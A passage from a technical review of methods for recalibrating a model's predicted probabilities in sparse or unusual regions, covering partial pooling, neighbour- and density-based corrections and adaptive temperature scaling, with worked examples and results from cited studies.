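The region in the example may be one of them. If its true accuracy is 0.55, the corrected probability of 0.74 is wrong by 0.19, while the observed frequency in 20 labels would typically be wrong by 0.11. With 500 labels, the pooled estimate would be wrong by 0.03. The bias from shrinkage is (1 − w) times the region's distance from the mean, so it is largest in regions that are both unusual and sparse.

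Such a region also has too few labels for anyone to tell that it is unusual, because a few ordinary regions with 20 labels have an observed gap just as large. If each region had 500 labels, a gap that large would appear in about one ordinary region in 800,000, so anyone who saw one would know that the assumed distribution did not fit.

Pooling still leaves this region with a smaller error than the 0.25 it would have with no correction. But pooling can also increase a region's error. If most regions are overconfident and one sparse region is underconfident, the correction will usually lower that region's probabilities when it should raise them.

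### Intervals that are right on average

The hierarchical model also gives an interval for each region. The variance after combining the two sources is wσ², so the 95% interval for the region with 20 labels is 0.74 ± 0.09, or 0.65 to 0.83. If the region's true rate were 0.55, the interval would contain it only when at most two of the 20 answers were right, which would happen in about one in 28,000 samples.

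Yet these intervals contain the truth in 95% of all regions if the hierarchical model is correct. They do so by covering ordinary regions too often and unusual ones too rarely:

| Size of true gap | Share of regions at least this far out | Coverage with 20 labels | Coverage with 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 99% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 67% | 91% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 9% | 84% |
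| 0.25 | under 1 in a million | under 0.1% | 62% |

In *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, Yu and Hoff (2016) found the same pattern in a simulation based on radon levels in Minnesota counties. They treated each county's observed mean as the truth and generated 10,000 new data sets. Coverage averaged about 95% but ranged from about 91% to 98% across counties, and was lowest in counties far from the overall mean.

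Even average coverage can fall below the nominal level if the true effects are not normally distributed. Armstrong and colleagues prove that it can be as low as 74% for a nominal 95% interval. The worst case arises when shrinkage is almost complete and every interval is approximately μ ± 1.96τ. A normal distribution has 5% of its values outside that range, but other distributions with the same standard deviation can have up to 1/1.96², or 26%. Armstrong and colleagues also construct somewhat wider intervals that restore 95% coverage for any distribution of effects, but only on average over units.

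Pooling shortens intervals much less when their coverage must be guaranteed for every region separately. Armstrong and colleagues cite a result that 95% intervals with such a guarantee can be at most 15% shorter, on average, than the usual intervals from each unit's own data. Their intervals for how growing up in different parts of the United States affects social mobility did not have this guarantee and were 75% to 88% shorter than the usual ones.

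Yu and Hoff construct intervals with 95% coverage in every group. A standard 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true value on each side. Theirs divides the 5% unequally, using the other groups to judge where the true value is likely to be. This shortens the interval when the group is near the overall mean and lengthens it when the group is far away. In the radon simulation, their intervals had an average width of 1.60, compared with 2.28 for standard ones. This reduction of about 30% exceeds the 15% limit because that limit assumes a known noise level, whereas Yu and Hoff had to estimate the noise from as few as two homes in a county.

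For labels that are either right or wrong, the accuracy determines the noise, so the reduction in interval width would probably be closer to 15%. With 11 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0.34 to 0.74. Shortening it by 15% would still leave a width of 0.34.

### Pooling in practice

*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) pools whole recalibration maps instead of single gaps. Each demographic group has its own three-parameter map, which can correct high and low scores differently. The parameters of all groups come from shared distributions, whose centre and spread are estimated partly from the labels. Applying the maps to unlabelled examples gives an estimate of how much a model's accuracy differs between two groups.

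With only ten labels, this method worked far better than comparing the groups' observed accuracies. For a neural network that predicts incomes, the average error in the estimated accuracy difference between racial groups fell from 16.5 percentage points to 3.9. Pooling does not explain the improvement, because fitting a separate map for each group, without shared distributions, gave a lower error of 3.2 points.

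Across the other models and data sets, pooled and separate maps also performed similarly in most cases. Pooling helped by avoiding occasional very large errors. For a naive Bayes model of violent reoffending, with 40 labels, the estimated difference between men and women was off by an average of 30.9 points with separate maps and 6.9 points with pooled maps.

Two groups provide very little information about how much groups vary, so the result depends on the priors the researchers chose for the shared distributions. When Ji and colleagues made those priors ten times as wide for the income model, the error with ten labels rose from about 3 points to 10, while the error with 1,000 labels hardly changed. The smaller group also made up at least 14% of every data set, so the experiments tested the method with few labels but not with rare groups.

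Muralidharan and Najmi (2015), in *Second Order Calibration*, worked with more than 20 billion pairs of a search query and an advertisement, most of which had appeared only a few times. They sorted the pairs into 10,000 bins by predicted click rate, estimated the distribution of true click rates within each bin, and then updated that distribution with each pair's own clicks. For example, if a bin's distribution has a mean of 2% and counts for as much as 100 showings, a pair with three clicks in 50 showings gets an estimate of (2 + 3)/(100 + 50) = 3.3%, instead of its raw rate of 6%.

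Ordinary recalibration improved the log-likelihood of new clicks by 0.32%, and adding each pair's own clicks raised this to 0.63%. Muralidharan and Najmi estimate that adding those clicks cut the mean squared error by about 27%. The reduction was largest for pairs with high predicted click rates, which had more clicks to learn from. They acknowledge that the method can be right on average but wrong for slices of the data, because the distribution for each pair depends only on its score. They note that calibrating each country separately helps but cannot solve the problem completely.

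Herlihy and colleagues evaluated a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They used samples of 5,000 patients, divided by race, age and gender into 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten members. They compared estimates of six performance measures, such as accuracy and the false negative rate, with values from a set of about 74,000 admissions. Empirical Bayes, a James–Stein estimator and their own regression method all had much lower errors than estimating each group separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Their regression method also gave intervals that had close to the intended coverage and were up to 20% narrower than standard ones, but they report coverage only as an average over all groups.

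In a second data set, on speech recognition, the method pulled the highest group error rate (for Black men) and the lowest (for white women) towards the mean. Treating the sample as 105 speakers instead of 4,282 recordings made the pull stronger. Shrinkage can therefore make a real disparity look smaller, especially when data are scarce.

Pooling can also be part of training. In *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025) first fitted a model to patients across all diagnoses, then fitted an adjustment for each diagnosis with a penalty that pulls the adjustment towards 0. Like a small τ, the penalty keeps the predictions for each diagnosis close to the common model unless the data strongly support a difference.

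The adjusted models were generally better calibrated than the common model, while their ranking of patients hardly changed. The penalised adjustment may not explain all of the improvement, because Xu and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to the adjusted models separately within each diagnosis, but recalibrated the common model only once, on all patients together. The 17 diagnoses had between 596 and 8,512 patients each. The researchers excluded diagnoses with fewer than 20 deaths, including overdose, which had 2,225 patients and 17 deaths, so the study provides no evidence about the diagnoses with the fewest deaths.

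### Reducing the harm to unusual regions

The simplest way to protect unusual regions is to pool less. In the example with 20 labels, raising the weight from 0.24 to 0.5 would cut the typical error from 0.19 to 0.14 in the region whose true accuracy is 0.55. But it would raise the average error over all regions from 0.044 to 0.051, which is slightly worse than making no correction.

In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) observe that practitioners often want less pooling than Bayesian inference recommends, partly because they worry about coverage at the true value. The researchers analyse a procedure that simulates new data from a fitted model and corrects the errors found there. In a simple one-parameter case, the procedure halved the pull towards the prior mean but also made the intervals too narrow. They were not fully convinced by the argument for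 using it.

Where the data allow it, a better option is to shrink each region towards a value predicted by a regression on group features, instead of towards the common mean. Herlihy's and Armstrong's teams both do this. Suppose the region with 20 labels is a low-resource language, and the regression predicts a gap of −0.20 for such languages, give or take 0.05. The estimated gap is then −0.20 + 0.24 × (−0.05) = −0.21, and the corrected probability is 0.59 instead of 0.74.

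This requires labels from other regions with the same feature. Five other low-resource languages with 20 labels each would be enough to estimate their average gap with a standard error of about 0.05. If the region is unusual for a reason that no other region shares, no feature can help, because the method would have to estimate the feature's effect from the same 20 labels. Larger samples may also be too small. Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences in the false negative rate between their 32 groups of diabetes patients, and they attribute this to the small sample rather than to equal performance.

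The amount of data in a region is itself a useful feature. Sparse regions may be overconfident as a group, since noise in a model's estimates makes its predictions too extreme. The regression that Armstrong and colleagues use can include each region's noise level, so small regions can have a different mean gap from large ones. If the average gap in sparse regions were −0.10, the region in the example would get a corrected probability of 0.66. Fifty sparse regions with 20 labels each would be enough to estimate that average with a standard error of about 0.015, so pooling can correct an error they share even when no single region has enough labels to reveal it.

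Another option is a prior with heavier tails, which gives extreme gaps more probability. Suppose 95% of regions have gaps with a standard deviation of 0.05, as before, but the other 5% have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 500 labels, a region with an observed gap of −0.25 is almost certainly one of the exceptional 5%, and its corrected probability falls from 0.58 to 0.55. With 20 labels, the region has only about a 20% chance of being exceptional, and its corrected probability falls from 0.74 to 0.71. A heavier-tailed prior therefore removes nearly all of the error where labels are plentiful but leaves most of it where they are scarce.

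Muralidharan and Najmi check whether the prior's tails are too light by calculating where each item's observed count falls in the distribution that the fitted model predicts. If the model fits, these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near the ends, the tails are too light, and they suggest using a mixture of several distributions instead. On their data, a single distribution fitted well, apart from a slight shortage of high click rates.

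They also warn that the check has little power for items with few observations, because any sensible prior then predicts nearly the same counts. Estimating the tails takes many regions, some with enough labels to stand out from the noise. If 5% of regions are exceptional and the calibration set covers only 20 regions, there is a 36% chance that it includes no exceptional region.

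## Recalibration from neighbours and local density

Partial pooling needs a list of regions, but many rare inputs don't belong to any listed region. A photograph may be unusual for its angle, or a patient for a particular combination of test results. Two kinds of recalibration work without a list. Neighbour-based methods average the model's errors over the most similar inputs. Density-based methods measure how isolated an input is and apply a correction suited to isolated inputs anywhere in feature space.

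### Averaging errors over similar inputs

Write y for the label of a calibration example (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and f for the predicted probability. The difference y − f is the residual. A single residual is very noisy. If the model predicts 0.9, the residual is either 0.1 or −0.9, even if the prediction is exactly right. Neighbour-based methods therefore average residuals around an input x, with more weight on nearer examples:

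estimated gap at x = Σ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

K is a kernel, a function that falls towards 0 as the distance between two inputs grows. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance and σ is the bandwidth. An example at x gets a weight of 1, an example one bandwidth away gets 0.37, and an example two bandwidths away gets 0.02.

The denominator, m(x), is the kernel mass around x. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that the variance of the estimate is at most C/m(x), where C is a constant. Dividing each K by m(x) gives weights w that add up to 1. The variance of the weighted average is the sum of each w² times the variance of its residual, and each residual's variance is at most 1/4. Since K never exceeds 1, K² is at most K, so the sum of w² is at most 1/m(x). The standard error is therefore at most 1/(2√m(x)), which is 0.05 for a mass of 100, 0.16 for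 10 and 0.5 for 1.

### Distant labels or noisy ones

A wider bandwidth raises the kernel mass, but in a sparse region the additional mass comes from somewhere else. Suppose a small cluster has ten calibration examples, on which the model is 90% confident but only 60% accurate. Two units away lies a cluster of 1,000 examples on which the model is 90% confident and 90% accurate. The true gap in the small cluster is −0.30. Treating each cluster as a single point, the Gaussian kernel gives these estimates for it:

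| Bandwidth | Kernel mass | Weight on the cluster's own labels | Average estimate | Noise (standard deviation) | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100% | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 84% | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 28 | 35% | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 378 | 3% | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

At a bandwidth of 2, the kernel mass is large and the noise is tiny, yet the estimate misses almost the whole gap. The variance bound covers only the noise, so an estimate with a large kernel mass can still be wrong. No bandwidth in the table gets the typical error much below 0.15. In the large cluster, by contrast, all four bandwidths work about equally well.

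An isolated input can have both problems at once. Suppose its three nearest calibration examples are 3, 3.5 and 4 bandwidths away. The Gaussian kernel puts 96% of the weight on the nearest one, so the estimate is essentially one label from a distant input. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−d/σ), falls off more slowly and gives the three examples 51%, 31% and 19% of the weight. Its estimate is less noisy, with an effective sample size (1 divided by the sum of the squared weights) of 2.6 instead of 1.1, but it gives more weight to labels from even further away.

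### Local calibration error

In *Local Calibration*, Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021) used this kind of average to measure calibration. Their local calibration error at an input is the absolute value of the kernel-weighted gap between confidence and accuracy, computed only from examples in the same confidence bin. They used a Laplacian kernel on neural network features reduced to fewer dimensions.

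With a very large bandwidth, every example in the bin counts equally and the measure becomes the bin's ordinary gap. With a very small one, only the nearest example counts. The largest local error in the data set is then close to 1 for almost any model, because at least one confident answer has a wrong answer as its nearest neighbour. Luo and colleagues plotted the largest local error against the bandwidth and chose a bandwidth between these extremes.

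For a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, the smallest average gap in any confidence bin was 0.0061, but the local errors of the photographs in that bin averaged 0.0411. Luo and colleagues conclude that overconfident and underconfident photographs form separate clusters within the bin. Sampling noise must also account for some of the difference, because it inflates any average of absolute gaps.

Their sample-size theorem requires about d/(α⁴ε²) examples to estimate the local error within ε at every input, where d is the number of features and α is the smallest expected kernel weight at any input. The most isolated input therefore determines how many examples are needed. If its kernel weight were a tenth as large, the theorem would require 10,000 times as many examples. That factor is probably too pessimistic, because the C/m(x) bound implies that ten times as many would keep the noise at that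 input the same. But if some input has almost no weight around it, neither calculation gives a useful guarantee.

The recalibration method LoRe replaces the confidence at x with the model's accuracy on neighbouring examples in the same confidence bin, weighted by their closeness to x. With a very large bandwidth, LoRe becomes histogram binning. If the bandwidth is very small, the new confidence is 1 when the model classified the nearest example correctly and 0 when it didn't. An isolated input can get a confidence close to 0 or 1 even at a moderate bandwidth if one neighbour has most of the weight.

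Luo and colleagues tested LoRe on four tasks by measuring the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin of any demographic or visual group. Without using the group labels, LoRe cut this worst gap by an average of 50% compared with no recalibration, and by 24% compared with the best method that uses only the score. One task was to predict whether an American community has an above-average crime rate, with communities grouped by their largest racial group. The worst gap was 0.588 without recalibration and 0.351 with LoRe. Fitting a separate temperature for each group gave 0.423, and histogram binning within each group gave 0.542.

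These results suggest that sharing labels across similar inputs can work better than recalibrating small groups separately. The absolute figures are less informative, because the crime data had only 500 test communities. The researchers divided these by group and then by confidence, so sampling noise alone would make the worst gap large.

### Training predictions to match their neighbourhood

LoRe needs the calibration examples every time it makes a prediction. Barbera and colleagues instead train a small network, called a LoCal Net, on top of an existing classifier. The network outputs new class scores and a new set of features. One part of its loss is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the kernel-weighted class frequencies among nearby examples. The other part is lower when the new features place examples of the same class close together. After training, the network needs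 no neighbours to make a prediction.

On three image data sets, LoCal Nets had the lowest average local calibration error. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.0079, compared with 0.0086 for the next-best method, which also uses kernels. The largest local error was far higher. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.702 for LoCal Nets and 0.703 for Platt scaling, and on images of tissue cells the other kernel method did slightly better than LoCal Nets (0.691 against 0.729). A maximum over tens of thousands of test inputs tends to come from places where few labels support the estimate, so these values don't establish that the model's predictions were that far off. But they also provide no evidence that LoCal Nets reduced the error in the worst neighbourhoods. Barbera and colleagues attribute Platt scaling's good result on CIFAR-100 to the small number of examples per class, which favours methods with few parameters.

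They also derive a bound on the average local error with three terms: how far the predictions are from the local frequencies, how noisy those frequencies are, and how far away the neighbours are. For a test set of 10,000 inputs, ten classes and 95% certainty, an input with an effective sample size of 1,000 contributes 0.17 to the noise term before averaging. An input with an effective sample size of 10 contributes 1.7, more than any possible error in a probability. If only 1% of inputs are that isolated, they add 0.017 to the average, so the bound can be small even though the local error on those inputs could be large.

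Another of their theorems shows that if a model is locally calibrated, event frequencies can differ only slightly between isolated and crowded inputs with the same confidence, apart from sampling error. With ten inputs in the smaller group, however, the allowance for sampling error is about 1.0 for a yes-or-no event, so the bound rules out no possible difference. The theorem also assumes that the kernel averages come from an arbitrarily large separate data set, which a sparse region lacks.

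### Learning which inputs count as similar

All of these methods depend on which inputs count as near. Features that a model learned for recognising objects or predicting words may put two inputs close together even though the model is overconfident on one and underconfident on the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) therefore train a network φ to arrange inputs by the kind of calibration error the model makes on them.

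The network is trained to maximise the average squared estimated gap. Suppose the model is underconfident by 0.2 on half of the inputs and overconfident by 0.2 on the rest. If φ mixes the halves, their residuals cancel, so the estimated gap and the objective are both 0. If φ separates them, the estimated gaps are 0.2 and −0.2, and the objective is 0.04.

Without a further constraint, φ could do even better by placing every training example far from all others. Each estimated gap would then equal the example's own residual. For a perfectly calibrated model that always predicts 0.8, the average squared residual is 0.16, four times the reward for finding the real pattern above. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty on isolated points:

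λ × average of [max(0, 20 − m)]²

Here m is the kernel mass around a training example and λ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no penalty when m is at least 20. The bandwidth and λ are chosen by adding the estimated gaps to the model's predictions and measuring the Brier score on validation data.

In a simulation with three clusters whose errors cancel in an ordinary reliability diagram, the method's estimated gaps had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. The method also recovered gaps that rose and fell in waves across the input space, except where the waves were both shallow and closely spaced. An ordinary network trained to predict the residuals directly failed with four or more waves, even when it had more parameters and three times as many rounds of training. These tests used two features and 8,000 training examples, which are favourable conditions for averaging. A correlation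 of 0.95 across all inputs is also compatible with large errors in a small cluster, and none of the simulated clusters was designed to be rare.

The researchers then applied the method to 12 language models from four families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All were base models, trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. They tested each model on three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the medical MedMCQA) and on HH-RLHF, where the task is to predict which of two responses a person preferred. For each of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, they selected one set of test examples with an estimated gap below −0.05 and another with an estimated gap above 0.05, then measured each set's calibration error on labels that the method had not used.

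In 18 combinations, the worse of the two sets had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the full test set. The largest difference was about 0.13, for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF. Because a search for poorly calibrated regions can find some that look bad only by chance, the researchers repeated the whole procedure on six combinations with shuffled training labels. The difference was between 0 and 0.063 with shuffled labels, compared with 0.049 to 0.135 with real ones. Chance may explain part of the result for some models, but not the overall pattern.

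The learned arrangement helped identify sets with above-average error. Kernel averages over the language models' own features identified one in 58% of combinations, compared with 80% for φ, and mostly showed general overconfidence.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also used the estimated gaps to correct confidence, which consistently reduced the error in the regions they had found. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often made it worse on inputs where it had been good. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the regions were found using that method.

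### What the penalty does to rare inputs

The miscalibrated regions in this study are mostly large. In the 18 combinations with a clear difference, the worst region contained 41% of test examples on average. The smallest of these regions contained 0.7% of the MMLU-Pro test set, or about eight questions, which is too few to establish a calibration error. The researchers do not report results by density, and they warn that the method may miss failures on underrepresented groups.

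The penalty makes small regions especially hard to find. During training, the method computes kernel masses within batches of 1,024 examples. A region with 1% of inputs has about ten examples in a batch, so even if φ maps them all to the same point, their mass is only about 10. A region needs about 2% of inputs to reach a mass of 20 from its own examples alone.

Suppose the model has 90% confidence but only 60% accuracy in the region that holds 1% of examples. Keeping that region separate adds about 0.0011 to the objective, including the contribution of noise. It also incurs a penalty of λ, because 1% of examples each fall short by 10, and 0.01 × 10² = 1. In the wave simulations, values of λ between 0.001 and 0.01 worked best. At 0.001 the penalty nearly equals the reward, but at 0.01 it is about nine times as large, so the network scores better by moving the rare inputs next to more common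 ones.

Recalibrating from neighbours can help in a rare region if the common inputs nearby have a similar error, because their labels can then be used to estimate the rare region's error. If their error is different, the estimate will be wrong. The training objective favours neighbours with similar errors, but a region with 1% of the data has little influence on how the network arranges the other inputs.

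The penalty is also stricter than the final estimate requires. For new inputs, the method averages over up to 20,000 training examples. About 200 of these would come from the 1% region, which gives a standard error of about 0.035 at an accuracy of 60%. A lower mass target or larger batches would let φ keep such a region separate. A region with 0.1% of inputs would have only about 20 examples, so loosening the penalty would mostly add noise.

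Distance in the learned space is a poor warning that an input is unusual. The network scales its output to length 1, so no two inputs can be more than 2 units apart in that space. An unusual input may land among familiar ones and get a confident correction based on their errors.

### Mixing local frequencies with a global prediction

A more cautious approach keeps the prediction from an ordinary recalibration map and moves it only partway towards the local frequencies. Wang, Yu and Ming (2026), in *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, use this formula for each class:

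new probability = (1 − α) × global prediction + α × frequency among the k nearest calibration examples

The frequency includes one imaginary example spread evenly over the classes, which prevents probabilities of exactly 0. The method chooses α and k separately for each new input. It predicts each neighbour's label from the other neighbours and the global prediction, then keeps the combination of α and k with the lowest log loss, giving nearer neighbours more influence. With 10,000 calibration examples, k ranges from 10 to 50.

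A simulation with 100 features shows why the global prediction is worth keeping alongside the local correction. Where the true probability was between 0.35 and 0.65, the outcome's frequency among 50 neighbours was off by 0.097 on average, and the network's own prediction by 0.107. Over all inputs, the neighbour frequency was off by 0.106 and the network's prediction by 0.094. On real tabular and image data, adding the local correction to existing recalibration methods often, but not always, lowered both their log loss and their expected calibration error.

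Using a fixed number of neighbours keeps the noise about the same everywhere, since at least ten labels always contribute, but the neighbours of an isolated input are further away. Wang and colleagues recognise that local frequencies may have weak support in sparse regions and rely on α to limit the effect.

Choosing α from the neighbours offers only partial protection. If a region has four calibration examples and lies near a dense cluster, at least six of the ten neighbours come from outside the region. The test mostly measures whether local frequencies work for those six. If they do, α will be high, and the rare input will get the cluster's frequencies. Partial pooling, by contrast, gives a region's own data less weight when there are few of them, regardless of the data in nearby regions.

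The method provably converges to the true probability at each input as the calibration set grows, if the density of the features never falls below some positive constant and probabilities change gradually with the features. Every neighbourhood then eventually contains enough examples, but the convergence rates under these assumptions imply that this can take an enormous calibration set when there are many features.

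### Pooling isolated inputs with each other

Density-based methods avoid the shortage of nearby labels by combining isolated inputs from all over feature space. In a calibration set of 10,000 examples, the most isolated 2% supply 200 labels. If accuracy is 0.8, estimating it from these labels gives a standard error of 0.028, compared with 0.126 for a single region with ten labels.

ProCal, which Xiong and colleagues developed after finding that classifiers are often less accurate on isolated photographs at the same confidence, comes in two versions. The density-ratio version estimates how confidence c and proximity D are distributed among correct answers and among wrong ones, then applies Bayes' rule:

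P(correct | c, D) = P(c, D | correct) P(correct) / [P(c, D | correct) P(correct) + P(c, D | wrong) P(wrong)]

In the earlier example where every answer has a confidence of 0.7, isolated inputs make up 36% of the correct answers and 83% of the wrong ones. The formula gives them a probability of 0.36 × 0.7/(0.36 × 0.7 + 0.83 × 0.3) = 0.5, which is their true accuracy. ProCal only has to estimate densities in two dimensions, even if the original model uses thousands of features.

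The other version, bin-mean-shift, divides the calibration examples into cells by confidence and proximity. It then adds λ × (accuracy − average confidence) to every prediction in a cell, where λ is between 0 and 1. In the example, predictions for the isolated inputs move from 0.7 to 0.5 with λ = 1, and to 0.6 with λ = 0.5. A smaller λ makes the correction less sensitive to noise, like the weight in partial pooling, but λ is the same for every cell. Unlike histogram binning, the shift preserves differences between predictions within a cell. Xiong and colleagues report that ProCal improved calibration on balanced, long-tailed and shifted image data.

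Atypicality-aware recalibration, from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, replaces the cells with a smooth function:

log new probability of class y = φ(a) × log old probability of y + s_y − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Here a is the atypicality of the input, φ(a) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂a² is a quadratic function (unrelated to the network φ above), and s_y is a score for each class that can correct for class imbalance. With 100 classes, there are 103 parameters to fit on the calibration set. The function φ(a) acts as an inverse temperature. In the earlier noise example, it could be 0.91 in the dense region and 0.27 in the sparse one, which gives the correct temperature for each (1.1 and 3.7).

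The quadratic lets the method make predictions for inputs that are more atypical than anything in the calibration set. But the curve there is extrapolated from less unusual inputs, and it may bend upwards, making the model more confident again. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that accounting for atypicality improved a skin-lesion classifier's performance across groups with different skin tones, even though the method had no data on which group each patient belonged to.

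Density-aware calibration, from *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, also varies the temperature. It divides the class scores by a constant plus a weighted sum of the input's neighbour distances in the network's layers. Users can combine it with other recalibration methods. It is mainly meant to keep confidence reliable when the inputs change, for example because of blur or noise. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* reports better calibration under such changes, with little loss on ordinary inputs. Good results on corrupted photographs are useful evidence about inputs far from the training data, but they may not carry over to clear photographs of rare objects.

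### When isolated inputs err in different ways

Pooling by density assumes that inputs with the same confidence and isolation have similar calibration errors, whatever makes them rare. There is some reason to expect this, because estimation noise makes predictions too extreme wherever training data are thin. But inputs can be isolated for different reasons. A blurred photograph may be far from its neighbours because it is hard to recognise, and lowering the model's confidence would help. A patient whose blood test is a hundred times the normal level is also far from other patients, but the diagnosis may be obvious, and lowering the model's confidence would do harm.

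Barbera and colleagues illustrate the problem with two regions that have the same density and the same predicted probability of 0.6. The event happens 55% of the time in one and 65% in the other. If the regions are equally large, the pooled frequency is 60%, so a density-based correction changes nothing. More data or finer bins for confidence and density would not help, because both are the same in the two regions.

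As with partial pooling, the method can make calibration worse in a region unlike the others. Suppose ten equally large sparse regions all have a confidence of 0.8, but the accuracy is 0.6 in nine of them and 0.8 in the tenth. The pooled accuracy is 0.62, so the method lowers every confidence to 0.62. The error in the tenth region rises from 0 to 0.18, but any average over isolated inputs would show an improvement, since the root-mean-square error over the ten regions falls from 0.19 to 0.06.

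A partial check is to divide the isolated calibration examples by something other than density, such as language, image quality or predicted class, and compare the groups' calibration gaps. With 200 isolated examples in two equal groups and an accuracy near 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.057. The gaps would have to differ by about 0.16 for the check to detect the difference 80% of the time. It can therefore detect a large difference between broad types of rare input, but it cannot show that a particular region with ten examples is well calibrated.

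The two approaches can also be combined. A density-based method could supply the global prediction in Wang and colleagues' formula, or the starting point for partial pooling. An isolated input would then start with the correction typical of isolated inputs, and that correction would change only if enough nearby labels supported a different one.

### Returning to the base rate

Another response to sparse data is to let the prediction approach the base rate, the overall frequency of each class. Dey and colleagues do this with kernel density forests and kernel density networks. They start from a trained forest or ReLU network, which divides the input space into pieces, and place a bell-shaped kernel over the training examples in each piece. They use the kernels to estimate how dense each class is around an input, then combine these densities with the base rates through Bayes' rule to get the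 predicted probability.

The kernels shrink towards 0 away from the data, but the ratio between two of them can still become extreme. The method therefore adds a small constant to the density of every class. Suppose the base rate of an event is 10%, and near some training examples the density is 0.5 for cases with the event and 0.01 for cases without it. Without the constant, the predicted probability is 0.1 × 0.5/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85. Further out, where both densities are 10,000 times smaller, an added constant of 0.001 outweighs them, and the prediction is 0.104, close to the base rate.

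Predicting the base rate far from the training data prevents the near-certainty that ReLU networks can reach there. But the base rate mostly reflects common inputs, so it can be a poor prediction for a rare input, even when the model has learned nothing about that input. Regularisation towards the overall rate has the same weakness. For example, if 10% of patients in a hospital die, the rate among the few patients over 105 is probably much higher.

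Reverting to the base rate can cause severe underconfidence when there are many balanced classes. With 100 equally common classes, a classifier's confidence would approach 1% on isolated inputs. If it classifies 40% of them correctly because some learned features remain useful, it is underconfident by 39 percentage points. An ordinary network with the same accuracy and 79% confidence on these inputs would be overconfident by the same amount.

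Labelled examples can provide a better fallback prediction than the base rate. If 60 of 200 isolated calibration cases have the event, its frequency among isolated inputs is about 30%, give or take 6 percentage points. If the base rate is 10%, predicting 30% instead would make the predictions right on average for isolated inputs of that kind. A new input from a region that supplied none of the 200 cases could still have almost any event rate.

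## Recalibrators with shared parameters

Averaging over neighbours or over isolated inputs requires labelled examples that resemble the new input in some way. A recalibrator whose parameters are fitted on other regions can correct predictions in a region with no labels. How well this works depends on how much the correction can vary between regions, and on whether the model's errors in the new region resemble its errors in the others.

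### One temperature for all inputs

Temperature scaling uses the whole calibration set to estimate one number. A sparse region hardly affects that number and gets the same correction as everything else, which is fine if the model is about equally overconfident everywhere. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, studied a case where overconfidence varies. They used ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. Each combination of type and severity is a domain, and the original photographs are another, for a total of 76. For one classifier, the average ECE within a domain was 6.93% without recalibration and 6.99% with a single temperature. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also notes that a temperature fitted to one data set transfers poorly to others.

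### A temperature computed from the input

A more flexible approach uses a shared function to set the temperature. In *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021) trained a neural network to compute a temperature for each prediction. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) also gave each input its own temperature. They point out that a single temperature usually lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, although some inputs need more confidence and others less.

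The method of Yu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature on the labelled examples of each domain.
2. Pair the last-layer features of every example with its domain's temperature.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features.
4. For a new input, calculate the temperature from its features, without needing to know its domain.

All the data contribute to the regression coefficients, so a sparse region can get a different temperature only if its features differ. Suppose the regression has one feature. About half of the examples have a value of 0 and need a temperature of 1, and about half have a value of 1 and need a temperature of 2. The remaining 0.1% come from a rare domain and have a value of 0.5, but need a temperature of 4. The regression gives them a temperature of about 1.5, because so few examples barely move the fitted line. For a yes-or-no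 event, a prediction of 0.95 in that domain becomes 0.88 when it should become 0.68.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on domains absent from the calibration data. The table gives the average ECE within those domains for a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Data | No recalibration | One temperature | Temperature from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
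| Microscope images of cells (RxRx1) | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Landmarks, grouped by user (GLDv2) | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

On the cell images, the regression was trained on only four temperatures, one for each training domain. Its ECE was 2.9% on new images from those domains, about half its ECE on unseen domains. In all three data sets, it beat the single temperature in more than half of the unseen domains and did slightly worse in the rest.

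In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a layer to language models that computes a temperature for every token (a word or piece of a word). They fitted it on a general collection of instructions and answers, then tested it on unrelated questions. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, the ECE was 0.298 without recalibration, 0.270 with one temperature and 0.125 with the new layer. For Qwen-7b-Chat on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the new layer lowered the ECE only from 0.272 to 0.254.

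Some of the improvement may come from a change in the loss rather than from adapting to the input. Xie and colleagues made the loss push the probabilities towards equality whenever the model's top token is wrong. Raising the weight on those tokens from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered the ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113, but they found that results on TriviaQA began to worsen at such a high weight.

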